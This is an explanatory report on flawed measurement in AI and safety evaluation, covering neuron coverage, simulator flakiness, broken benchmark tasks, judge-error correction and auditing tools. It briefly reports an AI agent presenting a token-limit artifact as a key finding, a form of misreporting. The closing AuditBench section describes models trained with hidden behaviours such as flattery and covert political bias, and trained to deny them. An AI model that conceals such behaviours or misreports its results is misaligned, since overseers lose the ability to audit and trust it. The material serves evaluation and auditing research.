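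How a measure is calculated matters because two different measures may share a name. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It equals *e*^(*L*/*N*), where *L* is the model's total loss on the text. Some programs take *N* as the number of words, and others as the number of tokens, the pieces into which a model divides text.

| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
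|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

Llama's perplexity is half of OPT's by one definition and 72% of OPT's by the other, although both definitions use the same losses. A reader would learn very little from comparing a figure in one column with a figure in the other.

Records of individual items can show whether two evaluations used the same questions. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three models and compared the results with the official ones. On one benchmark, the two runs followed the same recipe but had no test items in common, because a data-processing program had changed the order of the rows. Average scores alone would not have revealed this.

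By May 2026 the collection held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, but many records are incomplete. Averaged over the 31 formats, only 27% of results name the service that ran the model and only 23% give the temperature. The format allows incomplete records so that the collection can include older results. This is sensible for a research archive, but a safety case would need a stricter rule, because readers cannot tell whether two scores are comparable if neither record gives the settings.

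Some outside projects already use the format. Drupal's *[Layer 2] Cross-project result envelope tracking (every_eval_ever 0.2.2 + additional_details)* shows that the web-publishing project chose it to exchange results between its own harnesses. *Evaluation Cards* describes a monitoring tool that checks 101,843 results for comparability and missing documentation. The format does not yet fully support systems in which several models work together. A reviewer quoted in the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* asked how to record an evaluation in which one model delegates to another.

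## Whether coverage meters and simulators measure what matters

A coverage percentage is useful evidence only if tests with higher coverage tend to find more faults, and a simulation is useful only if it resembles the real world. Fixing bugs in the tool doesn't ensure either of these. Qualifying the tool may not help either, if qualification only confirms that the tool meets its own requirements. An engineer also needs evidence that the tool's output is related to failures of the real system.

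### What neuron coverage counts

Neuron coverage comes from Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, who modelled it on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. For a set of tests *T* and a network with a set of neurons *N*, it is

coverage = (number of neurons *n* with out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one test *x* in *T*) / (number of neurons in *N*)

Here out(*n*, *x*) is the output of neuron *n* on test *x*, and *t* is a threshold the tester chooses. The formula printed in the paper has "for all" tests instead of "at least one", but the text makes the intended meaning clear.

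Suppose a network has four neurons, and two tests produce these outputs:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Test B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0, the tests cover neurons 1, 2 and 3, so coverage is 75%. Coverage falls to 50% with a threshold of 0.5 and to 25% with 0.75, so a coverage figure can't be interpreted without its threshold. The formula also doesn't account for whether the network's answers are right, so coverage would be the same if the network got both tests wrong.

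Tests that reach full coverage can still miss an obvious fault. The toy network from earlier outputs the absolute value of *x*. The tests *x* = 0.5 and *x* = −0.5 each switch on a different one of its two hidden neurons, so together they give 100% coverage at a threshold of 0. If the output must stay below 0.9, both tests pass, but *x* = 1 fails.

Code coverage has the same weakness, but a line of code that never ran is at least a definite gap, because the tests couldn't have revealed a bug in it. Faults in a neural network seldom lie in a single neuron. They more often come from the way many neurons combine, but neuron coverage counts each neuron separately.

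### What DeepXplore claimed

DeepXplore generates tests by comparing several networks trained for the same task. It starts from an input that they all put in the same class *c*, then changes the input step by step to increase

(sum of the other networks' scores for *c*) − λ₁ × (one network's score for *c*) + λ₂ × (output of a neuron not yet covered)

The first two terms push one network away from the others' answer. The third, weighted by λ₂, raises coverage. When two networks put an input in different classes, at least one is wrong, so nobody has to label the input to find an error.

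Pei and colleagues found thousands of such inputs for 15 networks. One driving network correctly turned left, but turned right into a guardrail when the image was slightly darker.

They also argued that neuron coverage measures how thorough a set of tests is. Ten random inputs ran all the code of every network but activated at most 34% of any network's neurons. This shows that code coverage is a poor measure for networks, but it doesn't show that neuron coverage is a good one. They had better evidence that neuron coverage responds to variety among inputs. In a digit classifier, two images of the same digit had about 74 active neurons in common, compared with 46 for two different digits.

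Pei and colleagues also tested whether aiming for coverage helps to find errors. They ran DeepXplore on 2,000 digit images with and without its coverage term, three times each. Adding the term raised coverage by just over one percentage point, but the number of inputs on which the networks disagreed fell from a total of 2,394 to 2,114. They considered the smaller sets better because they were more diverse, while a larger set may contain many versions of the same fault. However, they measured diversity by how much the pixels had changed from the original image, and a bigger change does not necessarily expose a different fault.

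### What later experiments found

A test generator that searches for errors and coverage together can find many errors even if coverage contributes nothing. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) concluded from preliminary experiments that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the search for adversarial inputs.

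Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) reported a much larger experiment a year later in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They added a term to two standard attacks to make them activate more neurons, and generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks, six that classify images and two that steer a car. They calculated how coverage correlated with three qualities of a test suite, with 64 results for each.

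| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Finds defects | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Contains natural-looking inputs | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Leads to a balanced range of outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

A "defect" here is a successful attack. The extra term probably interfered with the attack, since a change that switches on unused neurons is not always the one that best fools the network. The results are therefore strong evidence against raising coverage for its own sake when generating tests, but weaker evidence about using coverage to judge tests collected in another way. Harel-Canada and colleagues limit their claim similarly, writing that they do not consider neuron coverage useless.

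### A newer measure with new problems

Researchers responded by designing better measures. One of the best known, NLC (2023), has no threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together.

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that NLC, a coverage measure based on the variance of neuron outputs, can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5. NLC's creators prevented such drops by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. In this example, the final score is 62.5 if the tester starts with 5 and −5, and 100 if the tester starts with 10 and −10.

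The effect is smaller on real networks, but still noticeable. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times for each of six combinations of network and dataset, the gap between the highest and lowest scores ranged from 0.84% to 10.42%. They also found that the last layer always contributed more than 89% of the total, so the score hardly reflects the rest of the network.

NLC's creators argue that coverage of a network does not have to work like code coverage, and that developers should make the score as high as they can. Kim and colleagues accept that this could be useful in a test generator, but object that the score has no maximum, so developers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing. Two of these critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, helped create a rival measure called surprise adequacy, but anyone can check their objection mathematically.

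### Coverage of language models

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough recent study of coverage on language models, tested seven coverage measures on models including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. The study started with 5,000 sentences that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 altered versions that the model still classified correctly or 5,000 that it misclassified. A measure that detects errors should rise much more when the added sentences are misclassified.

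On average, the errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than the harmless changes did. For example, on models like Llama 2, a measure that counts neurons whose outputs go outside the range seen in training rose by 21.6 percentage points with harmless changes and 22.1 with errors. Almost all of the increase came from adding new sentences of any kind. With a low threshold, ordinary neuron coverage of BERT was already 100% before any were added.

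Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared a normal set of sentences with sets made of near-copies of a few sentences, and the measures ranked the sets as expected in 26 of 33 cases. When they compared sentences from one class with a mixture from two classes, the ranking was as expected in 30 of 33.

Kim and colleagues dispute that first kind of ranking, because noisy copies of 100 well-chosen images can activate a network in almost as many different ways as the full set. For most purposes, the copies probably are less varied. But a tester can often find duplicates and count classes without measuring neurons, so coverage is most likely to be useful before anyone has labelled the tests.

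The best result for coverage came from using it to guide a generator. Out of 10,000 altered sentences, random changes produced 1,589 errors, while keeping the changes that raised any of three coverage measures produced 2,045, or 29% more. Ordinary neuron coverage alone added only 15 errors. Ren and colleagues compared equal numbers of sentences rather than equal computing time, so a longer random search might have found as many.

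### Choosing which tests to label

Teams often have far more unlabelled inputs than people can label. Test selection tools choose the inputs most likely to be worth labelling, such as those for which the network's prediction is least certain.

The best strategy for selecting test cases depends on the task. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on language models that analyse program code. The strategies differed significantly in how many failures they found, and a different one did well on each of three tasks: finding duplicated code, predicting vulnerabilities and recognising shortcuts that will need fixing later.

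A tool that is good at finding failures may be bad at estimating how often they happen. If it picks the 100 hardest inputs out of 10,000 and the network fails on 40 of them, the failure rate across all 10,000 could be anywhere between 0.4% and nearly 100%. Without a correction for how the tool chose the inputs, 40% is a poor estimate of the failure rate in normal use. For this reason, *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) treats finding failures and estimating their frequency as separate purposes, and compares 15 selection methods on 13 networks.

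### When the generated tests are invalid

The number of failures a test generator finds is meaningful only if its tests are valid. A generator that alters images can distort one until it no longer shows anything, or turn it into an image of something else. Suppose it alters a handwritten 3 until people read it as an 8, but keeps the label "3". The test then fails a network that correctly answers "8" and passes one that answers "3".

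DeepXplore compares several networks, so it does not need labelled inputs, but the inputs must still be valid. Two networks may disagree about a meaningless picture without either having a fault that matters.

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) studied five generators, including DeepXplore, on three image classification tasks. It counts an input as valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task. The study used two automatic checkers and 220 human assessors to judge validity.

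The automatic checkers judged 84% of the generated inputs valid. Each checker uses a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The network rebuilds images unlike its training data poorly, and the checker rejects any image whose rebuilding error exceeds a set limit. In one of the checkers, the user can choose this limit so that a given share of normal images, such as 1%, is wrongly rejected. The share of tests judged invalid therefore depends partly on where the limit is set.

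The checkers' verdicts matched human judgement 78% of the time. They differed on about 22% of inputs, more than the 16% the checkers rejected, so the true share of invalid tests could be well above or below 16%. Riccio and Tonella also found that some valid inputs did not keep their original label, and these checkers do not test for that.

Later studies have relied more on people. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) left out automatic checkers because they overlook changed labels. Instead, two of its 364 participants independently assessed each image, either choosing a class for it or marking it as invalid. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) also asks people how realistic the images look. Human assessment is expensive, but until people have checked a generator's tests, its failure count is best treated as an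 upper limit on the number of real failures.

### Running the same scenario twice

A more basic problem with simulators is that the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next. Testers call such a test flaky.

*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that results from CARLA, a driving simulator built on a game engine, varied significantly between runs with the same starting conditions and events. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues later found a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA to be potentially flaky. The causes included bugs in the simulator and its use of a rendering engine.

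Other projects report much lower rates of flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) puts the rate at 1% to 5%, depending on what counts as a failure. The rate also depends on the simulators and scenarios, so a team should measure it for its own tests rather than rely on a published figure.

Differences in timing can make identical tests produce different results. If the simulator and the driving software run as separate programs, a busy computer might delay the command to brake by, say, 50 milliseconds. At 72 kilometres per hour, the car travels another metre in that time, which can turn a near miss into a collision.

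If a scenario fails with probability *p* on each independent run, two runs give different verdicts with probability

2 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If a scenario fails one time in ten, two runs of it will give different results 18% of the time, and a tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. A useless repair can also look successful, because a scenario that failed before the change may pass afterwards by luck.

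The 2022 project discarded its flaky tests before building its dataset. That makes sense for training a prediction tool but is risky in a safety assessment. Scenarios in which the car only just avoids a collision are the most likely to pass on one run and fail on another, and they are also among the most important. Repeating them and reporting how often they fail is safer.

The variation may also come from the system being tested. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a lift simulator that always behaves the same way, connected to software that assigns lifts by randomised search. In that case the varying results are real behaviour, and suppressing them would hide part of what the system does.

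Some vendors advertise their simulators as fully deterministic. Determinism makes faults much easier to reproduce, but a simulator with the wrong tyre model will produce the same wrong result each time a test is repeated.

### Running the same scenario in two simulators

Running a test in a second simulator can reveal errors that repeating it in the first cannot. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) ran the same tests of a driver-assistance system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and found that the results differed. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) cites other studies in which simulators gave inconsistent results for the same scenario, and proposes trusting test results more when two simulators agree.

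*Two is Better Than One* (2023) tested a similar idea on software that keeps a car in its lane. It combined the results of two general-purpose simulators, giving priority to failures that occurred in both. The combination predicted failures on a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of a particular vehicle, better than either simulator alone. But the digital twin is itself a simulation, so the comparison does not show how well the method predicts failures on a road.

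Prioritizing failures that appear in both simulators reduces false alarms. For safety evidence, however, a failure in only one simulator still needs an explanation, because the other simulator may be wrong. Two simulators can also agree and both be wrong. If both leave out the effect of heavy rain on a radar, they may agree that the car is safe in the rain, much as two verifiers agreed on false proofs because they shared a library.

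### Comparing a simulator with the road

The most direct way to assess a simulator is to run the same manoeuvres on a test track and compare the results. Suppose a team measures how far a car travels after it starts to brake on dry asphalt:

| Speed | Track | Simulator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.6 m | 4.7 m | +0.1 m |
| 50 km/h | 12.9 m | 12.5 m | −0.4 m |
| 70 km/h | 25.2 m | 24.2 m | −1.0 m |

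A common summary is the root-mean-square error. For *n* simulated values *s* and measured values *m*, it is

√(((*s*₁ − *m*₁)² + … + (*s*ₙ − *m*ₙ)²) / *n*)

In this example it is 0.62 metres, but that figure doesn't show that the error grows with speed, or that the simulated car stops too soon at higher speeds. If the simulated car brakes from 70 kilometres per hour and stops 0.8 metres before a pedestrian, the real car would hit the pedestrian. The team should therefore compare the error with the safety margin in each scenario and check whether the simulated car stops too soon or too late. It should also repeat each track test, since real stopping distances vary.

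The comparison supports using the simulator only under the conditions the team measured. Using it at 60 kilometres per hour seems reasonable, but using it at 110 or on a wet road does not. Combinations of conditions also matter, because good results in rain at 30 kilometres per hour and on a dry road at 100 do not show that the simulator is accurate in rain at 100.

A driving simulator needs more than an accurate model of the brakes if a neural network has to detect the pedestrian first. The network may respond differently to a rendered person than to a real one, even if the two look alike to an engineer. Testers can check this by recreating real scenes in the simulator and comparing the network's outputs on each real image and its simulated counterpart.

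The team should also compare the final verdicts from the track and the simulator. Suppose it runs the same 100 scenarios in both, and the real car fails five while the simulated car passes all 100. The verdicts agree 95% of the time, but the simulator has missed every failure. The number of real failures the simulator reproduced is much more informative than the overall agreement.

### What the UN rules require

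Simulation now has a formal place in international vehicle rules. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) discusses one of the two parallel texts, UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, covers vehicle approval.

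UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet "strict credibility criteria". A simulation result therefore does not count just because the simulator is well known or widely used. According to the summary of the proposed technical regulation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a manufacturer also has to:

- run a safety management system, which UN News says auditors must check
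- validate the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- present a safety case that the system can perform the whole driving task safely
- monitor and report on safety after the vehicles are in use

Requiring all three kinds of testing is sensible, because the track and road tests can supply the data for checking the simulator, but it does not by itself determine how much error is acceptable. A draft guidance document, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, covers both confirmatory testing as part of the compliance assessment and frameworks for assessing a simulator's credibility. It was due to go to the responsible working party in September 2026. Confirmatory tests would be most useful near the edge of the simulator's validated range and in scenarios that the simulated car only just passed.

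Monitoring can expose errors that the original comparison missed. After a real collision, the manufacturer can recreate the scene in the simulator and run it many times. If the simulated car always stops in time, the simulator omits something that mattered in the collision, and the manufacturer has to reconsider the other scenarios that the car passed under similar conditions.

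## How evaluation software for language models gets scores wrong

To score a language model, an evaluation harness reads a task file, fits the task into a prompt template, sets up any tools the model may use, calls the model, passes the result to a grader, and combines the grades. A mistake at any step can raise or lower the score without leaving a visible sign.

### Task files

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of how well models fix software. Each task contains a bug report from an open-source Python project, the code before the fix, and tests the model cannot see. The model solves the task if its change passes every test. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and kept 500.

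Many of those 500 were still faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that 82 had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve:

- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded details that the description did not mention. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed.
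- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while its tests covered three.
- Seven tasks had other faults.

These 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%. Progress had slowed at a best score of 80.9%, close to that, which suggests the slowdown may have had more to do with the tests than with the models.

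Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. Its written reasoning on one of them included a parameter that the hidden tests required and that came from a later release of the software. OpenAI then found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks, so their training data had included some of the answers. Because faulty tests lowered the scores and leaked answers raised them, it is hard to tell whether 80.9% was too low or too high.

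The audit covered only tasks that a model often failed, so it mostly found tests that reject good work. Tests that accept bad work would be found in tasks that models passed. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) had already criticised SWE-bench Verified for having too few tests. It also reported that τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, counted empty responses as successful. The paper's Agentic Benchmark Checklist is meant to help developers find such faults in tasks and graders.

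OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later retracted the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 to be broken, while human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The true share could be higher because the other 445 tasks were not reviewed this closely.

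By then the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those tasks have tests that miss incomplete fixes. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required.

OpenAI has an interest in blaming benchmarks for its models' failures, but both audits also found faults that inflate scores, including those of OpenAI's models. The research group Epoch AI has also found flawed benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it had newly graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and did not have enough information to grade four others.

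### Prompt templates

The template determines the text that the model receives and often how the harness reads the answer. On a multiple-choice question, the harness can prompt the model to write the letter of an option. Alternatively, it can calculate the probability that the model assigns to the full text of each option and take the most probable one as the answer.

The second method puts long options at a disadvantage, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the correct option has five tokens, each with a probability of 80%, and a wrong option has one token with a probability of 40%:

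correct option: 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

wrong option: 40%

An evaluation harness can record a wrong answer where it would have recorded a right one if it had used the average probability per token. Scoring differences like this help explain why LLaMA 65B's MMLU score varied so much between harnesses.

Using the same prompt for every model can be unfair, because it may suit one model better than another. *Best Practice* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It recommends always grading every model in the same way, but allows evaluators to adapt the prompts to find out what each model can do. In that case, it recommends developing the prompts on one set of tasks and computing the final score on another.

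The network suggests tuning on 70% to 80% of the tasks and scoring on the rest. With a benchmark of 100 tasks, that leaves only 20 to 30 for the final score. A score of 50% on 25 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about 20 percentage points, which is too wide for most comparisons. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a small benchmark needs a different split.

### Tools and model calls

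An agent often works on a computer that the harness sets up, and faults in this environment can make scores too low or too high. In the original SWE-bench, some tests failed because of the operating system or the version of Python, even when the model's fix was correct. If the environment contains a solution file or lets the model find the answers online, the model can pass without solving the task. The network recommends disabling internet access where the task does not need it, isolating the environment, and searching the transcripts for signs of cheating.

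If the harness calls a model with a bad setting, the resulting failures can look like a weakness of the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set the limit on output tokens so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

If a token limit cuts off 22% of responses before they give an answer, and the harness counts missing answers as wrong, no model can score above 78%. A model that would otherwise get 90% would score about 70% if the limit affected easy and hard questions equally. Hard questions usually need more tokens, so the limit affects them more. The results then look like those of a model that struggles with hard questions, and only the transcripts show that the token limit cut off its responses.

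The company that serves the model can also affect the score. It may run a compressed version with less precise weights, allow less text in the prompt, or format the conversation incorrectly. The network recommends running a small trial and comparing the results with scores that the developer or others have published. This should expose a badly degraded model, but not a fault that also affected the published scores.

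### Grader errors and how to correct for them

A program can grade an answer that is a number or a piece of code with tests. For an essay or a conversation, evaluation software usually relies on another language model as a judge, and the judge makes mistakes.

Sensitivity and specificity measure those mistakes. For a judge that looks for unsafe answers, sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers it flags, and specificity is the share of safe answers it leaves unflagged. Lower sensitivity means more false passes, and lower specificity means more false alarms.

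Let *t* be the true rate of unsafe answers, *o* the observed rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. The judge flags a share *s* of the unsafe answers and a share 1 − *c* of the safe ones, so

*o* = *t* × *s* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *c*)

Multiplying out gives

*o* = *t* × (*s* + *c* − 1) + 1 − *c*

and solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*o* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) take this correction from a 1978 method that uses results from an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a condition is.

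Suppose the judge flags 10% of a model's answers, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The true rate is then

(0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.85 ≈ 5.9%

Out of 1,000 answers, about 59 are unsafe and 941 are safe. The judge flags 53 of the unsafe ones and 47 of the safe ones, so nearly half of its flags are false alarms.

The same judge would understate a high rate, flagging only 73% of the answers if 80% were unsafe. With these error rates, it overstates any true rate below a third and understates any above it. Raw scores therefore make a very safe model and a very unsafe one look more alike than they are.

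The formula can also give impossible results. If this judge flagged 4% of the answers, the corrected rate would be −1.2%. A judge with 95% specificity should flag about 5% even if every answer is safe, so either the sample was unusual or the estimate of specificity is too low. If *s* and *c* add up to 1, the judge flags safe and unsafe answers at the same rate, so its grades contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

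### How many human labels the correction needs

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people have to label some answers that the judge has also graded. Errors in these estimates add to the uncertainty of the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance, which in the symbols above is

[*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

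Here *n* is the number of answers that only the judge grades, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe answers that people label. The 95% margin is about 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Each row of the table applies this to a true rate of 5.9%, a sensitivity of 90%, 1,000 answers graded by the judge and 200 labeled by people.

| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
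| People label 200 random answers, no judge | ±3.3 |
| Judge with 95% specificity, 100 safe and 100 unsafe labels | ±5.2 |
| Judge with 95% specificity, 180 safe and 20 unsafe labels | ±4.2 |
| Judge with 99% specificity, 180 safe and 20 unsafe labels | ±2.4 |

The team would do better to ignore the 95% judge and have people label 200 random answers. Nearly all the answers are safe, so a small error in the specificity has a large effect, which is also why it helps to label more safe answers than unsafe ones. Lee and colleagues recommend a pilot with about ten labels of each kind to decide on the best split.

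The table also overstates the judge's usefulness, because it leaves out the work of finding unsafe answers first. If 5.9% of answers are unsafe, people would have to read about 340 random answers to find 20 unsafe ones, and about 1,700 to find 100. A judge is more useful when its specificity is very high, when failures are common, or when the team can reuse the labels for many evaluations.

### When a calibrated judge meets a new model

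Reusing labels is risky because a judge's error rates may differ from one model to another. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, gives agents real freelance projects, such as architectural plans and animated advertisements, and people decide whether a client would accept the results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace these people with an AI judge, an agent that opens and inspects the files. The judge's developers adjusted its threshold until its overall pass rate matched the human rate on four older models, then tried it on two newer ones.

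| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge accepted only about 3% of all the older models' work, so it can have accepted at most about 3% of their bad work. For GPT-5.5, it must have accepted at least 12% of the bad projects, even if it accepted every good one. Its specificity therefore fell when it graded a newer model, and correcting the score with the old error rates would not have fixed the error.

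The Center for AI Safety offers a plausible explanation for the judge's wrong scores. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model the client wanted was crude. To notice the flaws in the 3D model, a judge has to open the file in the right program and look at it, and current AI agents are bad at using such programs. Newer AI models probably produce more work that looks good on the surface. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so its scores can be used to compare models but not to measure how good any of them is.

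Lee and colleagues' correction still works if the new answers contain a different mix of good and bad work, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that they do. It recommends that evaluators justify using the same calibration for several models, and report how the judge's accuracy differs between those models.

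Suppose two models each give unsafe answers 10% of the time, and the judge correctly flags 90% of the unsafe answers from both. It also wrongly flags 5% of the first model's safe answers and 10% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes in an unfamiliar style. In total, the judge flags 13.5% of the first model's answers and 18% of the second's. Correcting both figures with the judge's error rates for the first model gives 10% and 15.3%, so the second model seems about 50% more likely to give an unsafe answer, even though the true rates are equal.

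### Judges that prefer their own work

A judge model may also favour its own answers. This bias is hard to measure, since a strong model may rate its own answer higher because that answer is better. A fair test needs answers from other sources that people have independently judged better than the model's.

Epoch AI's tests on tasks from its own staff's work could help show whether a model acting as judge favours its own output for reasons other than quality. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested, including those two, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If a model preferred its own output to work that did meet the standard, quality would not explain the preference, unless Epoch's staff were biased towards their own house style.

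According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce a judge's bias towards its own answers and could increase it. A harness can avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by using a judge from a different developer than the model being tested. This costs almost nothing, but it does not make the judge accurate, so someone still has to compare its grades with human grades.

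Human graders disagree with one another, so an automated grader can't realistically be expected to agree perfectly with any one of them. A better comparison is how often human graders agree with each other, which OpenAI's GDPval benchmark uses. Its automated grader agrees with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other, according to the Center for AI Safety.

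### From grades to a score

Even if every grade is right, the score depends on which tasks the benchmark contains. A score of 80.3% on the 731 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro has a 95% margin of error of about 2.9 percentage points. NIST, the American standards institute, tested more detailed statistical models, called generalised linear mixed models, on the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. It found that in many cases these statistical models measured the uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

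Such margins cover only chance variation. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the resulting error could be several times larger than 2.9 points, and adding more tasks with the same kinds of fault would not reduce it.

### Open tools for safety testing

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's harness, is one of several free tools for testing whether a model is safe. It handles model calls, errors and logs, and includes many ready-made benchmarks. The network recommends established harnesses because they reduce the risk of mistakes in custom code. However, Inspect will still run a faulty task or use a bad judge, so those risks remain.

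Other tools search for problems in models. NVIDIA's garak sends a model many prepared prompts and runs detectors on the replies. Security teams can build such tests with Microsoft's PyRIT, a toolkit that offers a choice of scorers to grade the replies. Petri, which Anthropic researchers helped to develop, uses an AI agent to turn short written instructions into long conversations with the model, and scores the conversations for concerning behaviour.

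All three can miss bad behaviour in two ways. The tool may fail to provoke the behaviour, or it may provoke it but fail to detect it. Sensitivity and specificity describe only the second kind of miss. Even a detector that recognises every unsafe reply will report nothing if the prompts never lead to one, so a clean report shows only that the detector flagged none of the replies to those prompts.

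False alarms are a serious problem when unsafe replies are rare. Suppose 1% of the replies to a scanner's prompts are unsafe, and its detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Out of 10,000 replies, the detector will flag 90 unsafe ones and 495 safe ones. About 85% of the flags are wrong, and a team that reads only a few of them may conclude that the scanner is useless.

### AuditBench

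To measure how often an auditing tool misses a problem, researchers need models with known problems. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 such models. SoundnessBench similarly tests verifiers on networks with planted counterexamples.

Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter users, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into models using either sample conversations that show it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either supervised training on answers that reveal nothing or a method called KTO, which also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with two methods at each stage gives 56 models.

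The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most experiments it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A language-model grader counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each of the 13 tool configurations, for a total of 896 audits per configuration.

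| What the agent had | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat and batches of text completions | 58.0% |
| Chat and batches of generated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and batches of replies with a forced opening | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of the same three techniques, without batches | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and "honesty" steering | 22.3% |

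The three best tools use simple techniques. They have the model continue a piece of raw text, write the user's next message, or continue a reply whose first words the tool has chosen. In the batch versions, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and returns all the results. The techniques did not help when the agent had to write each input itself.

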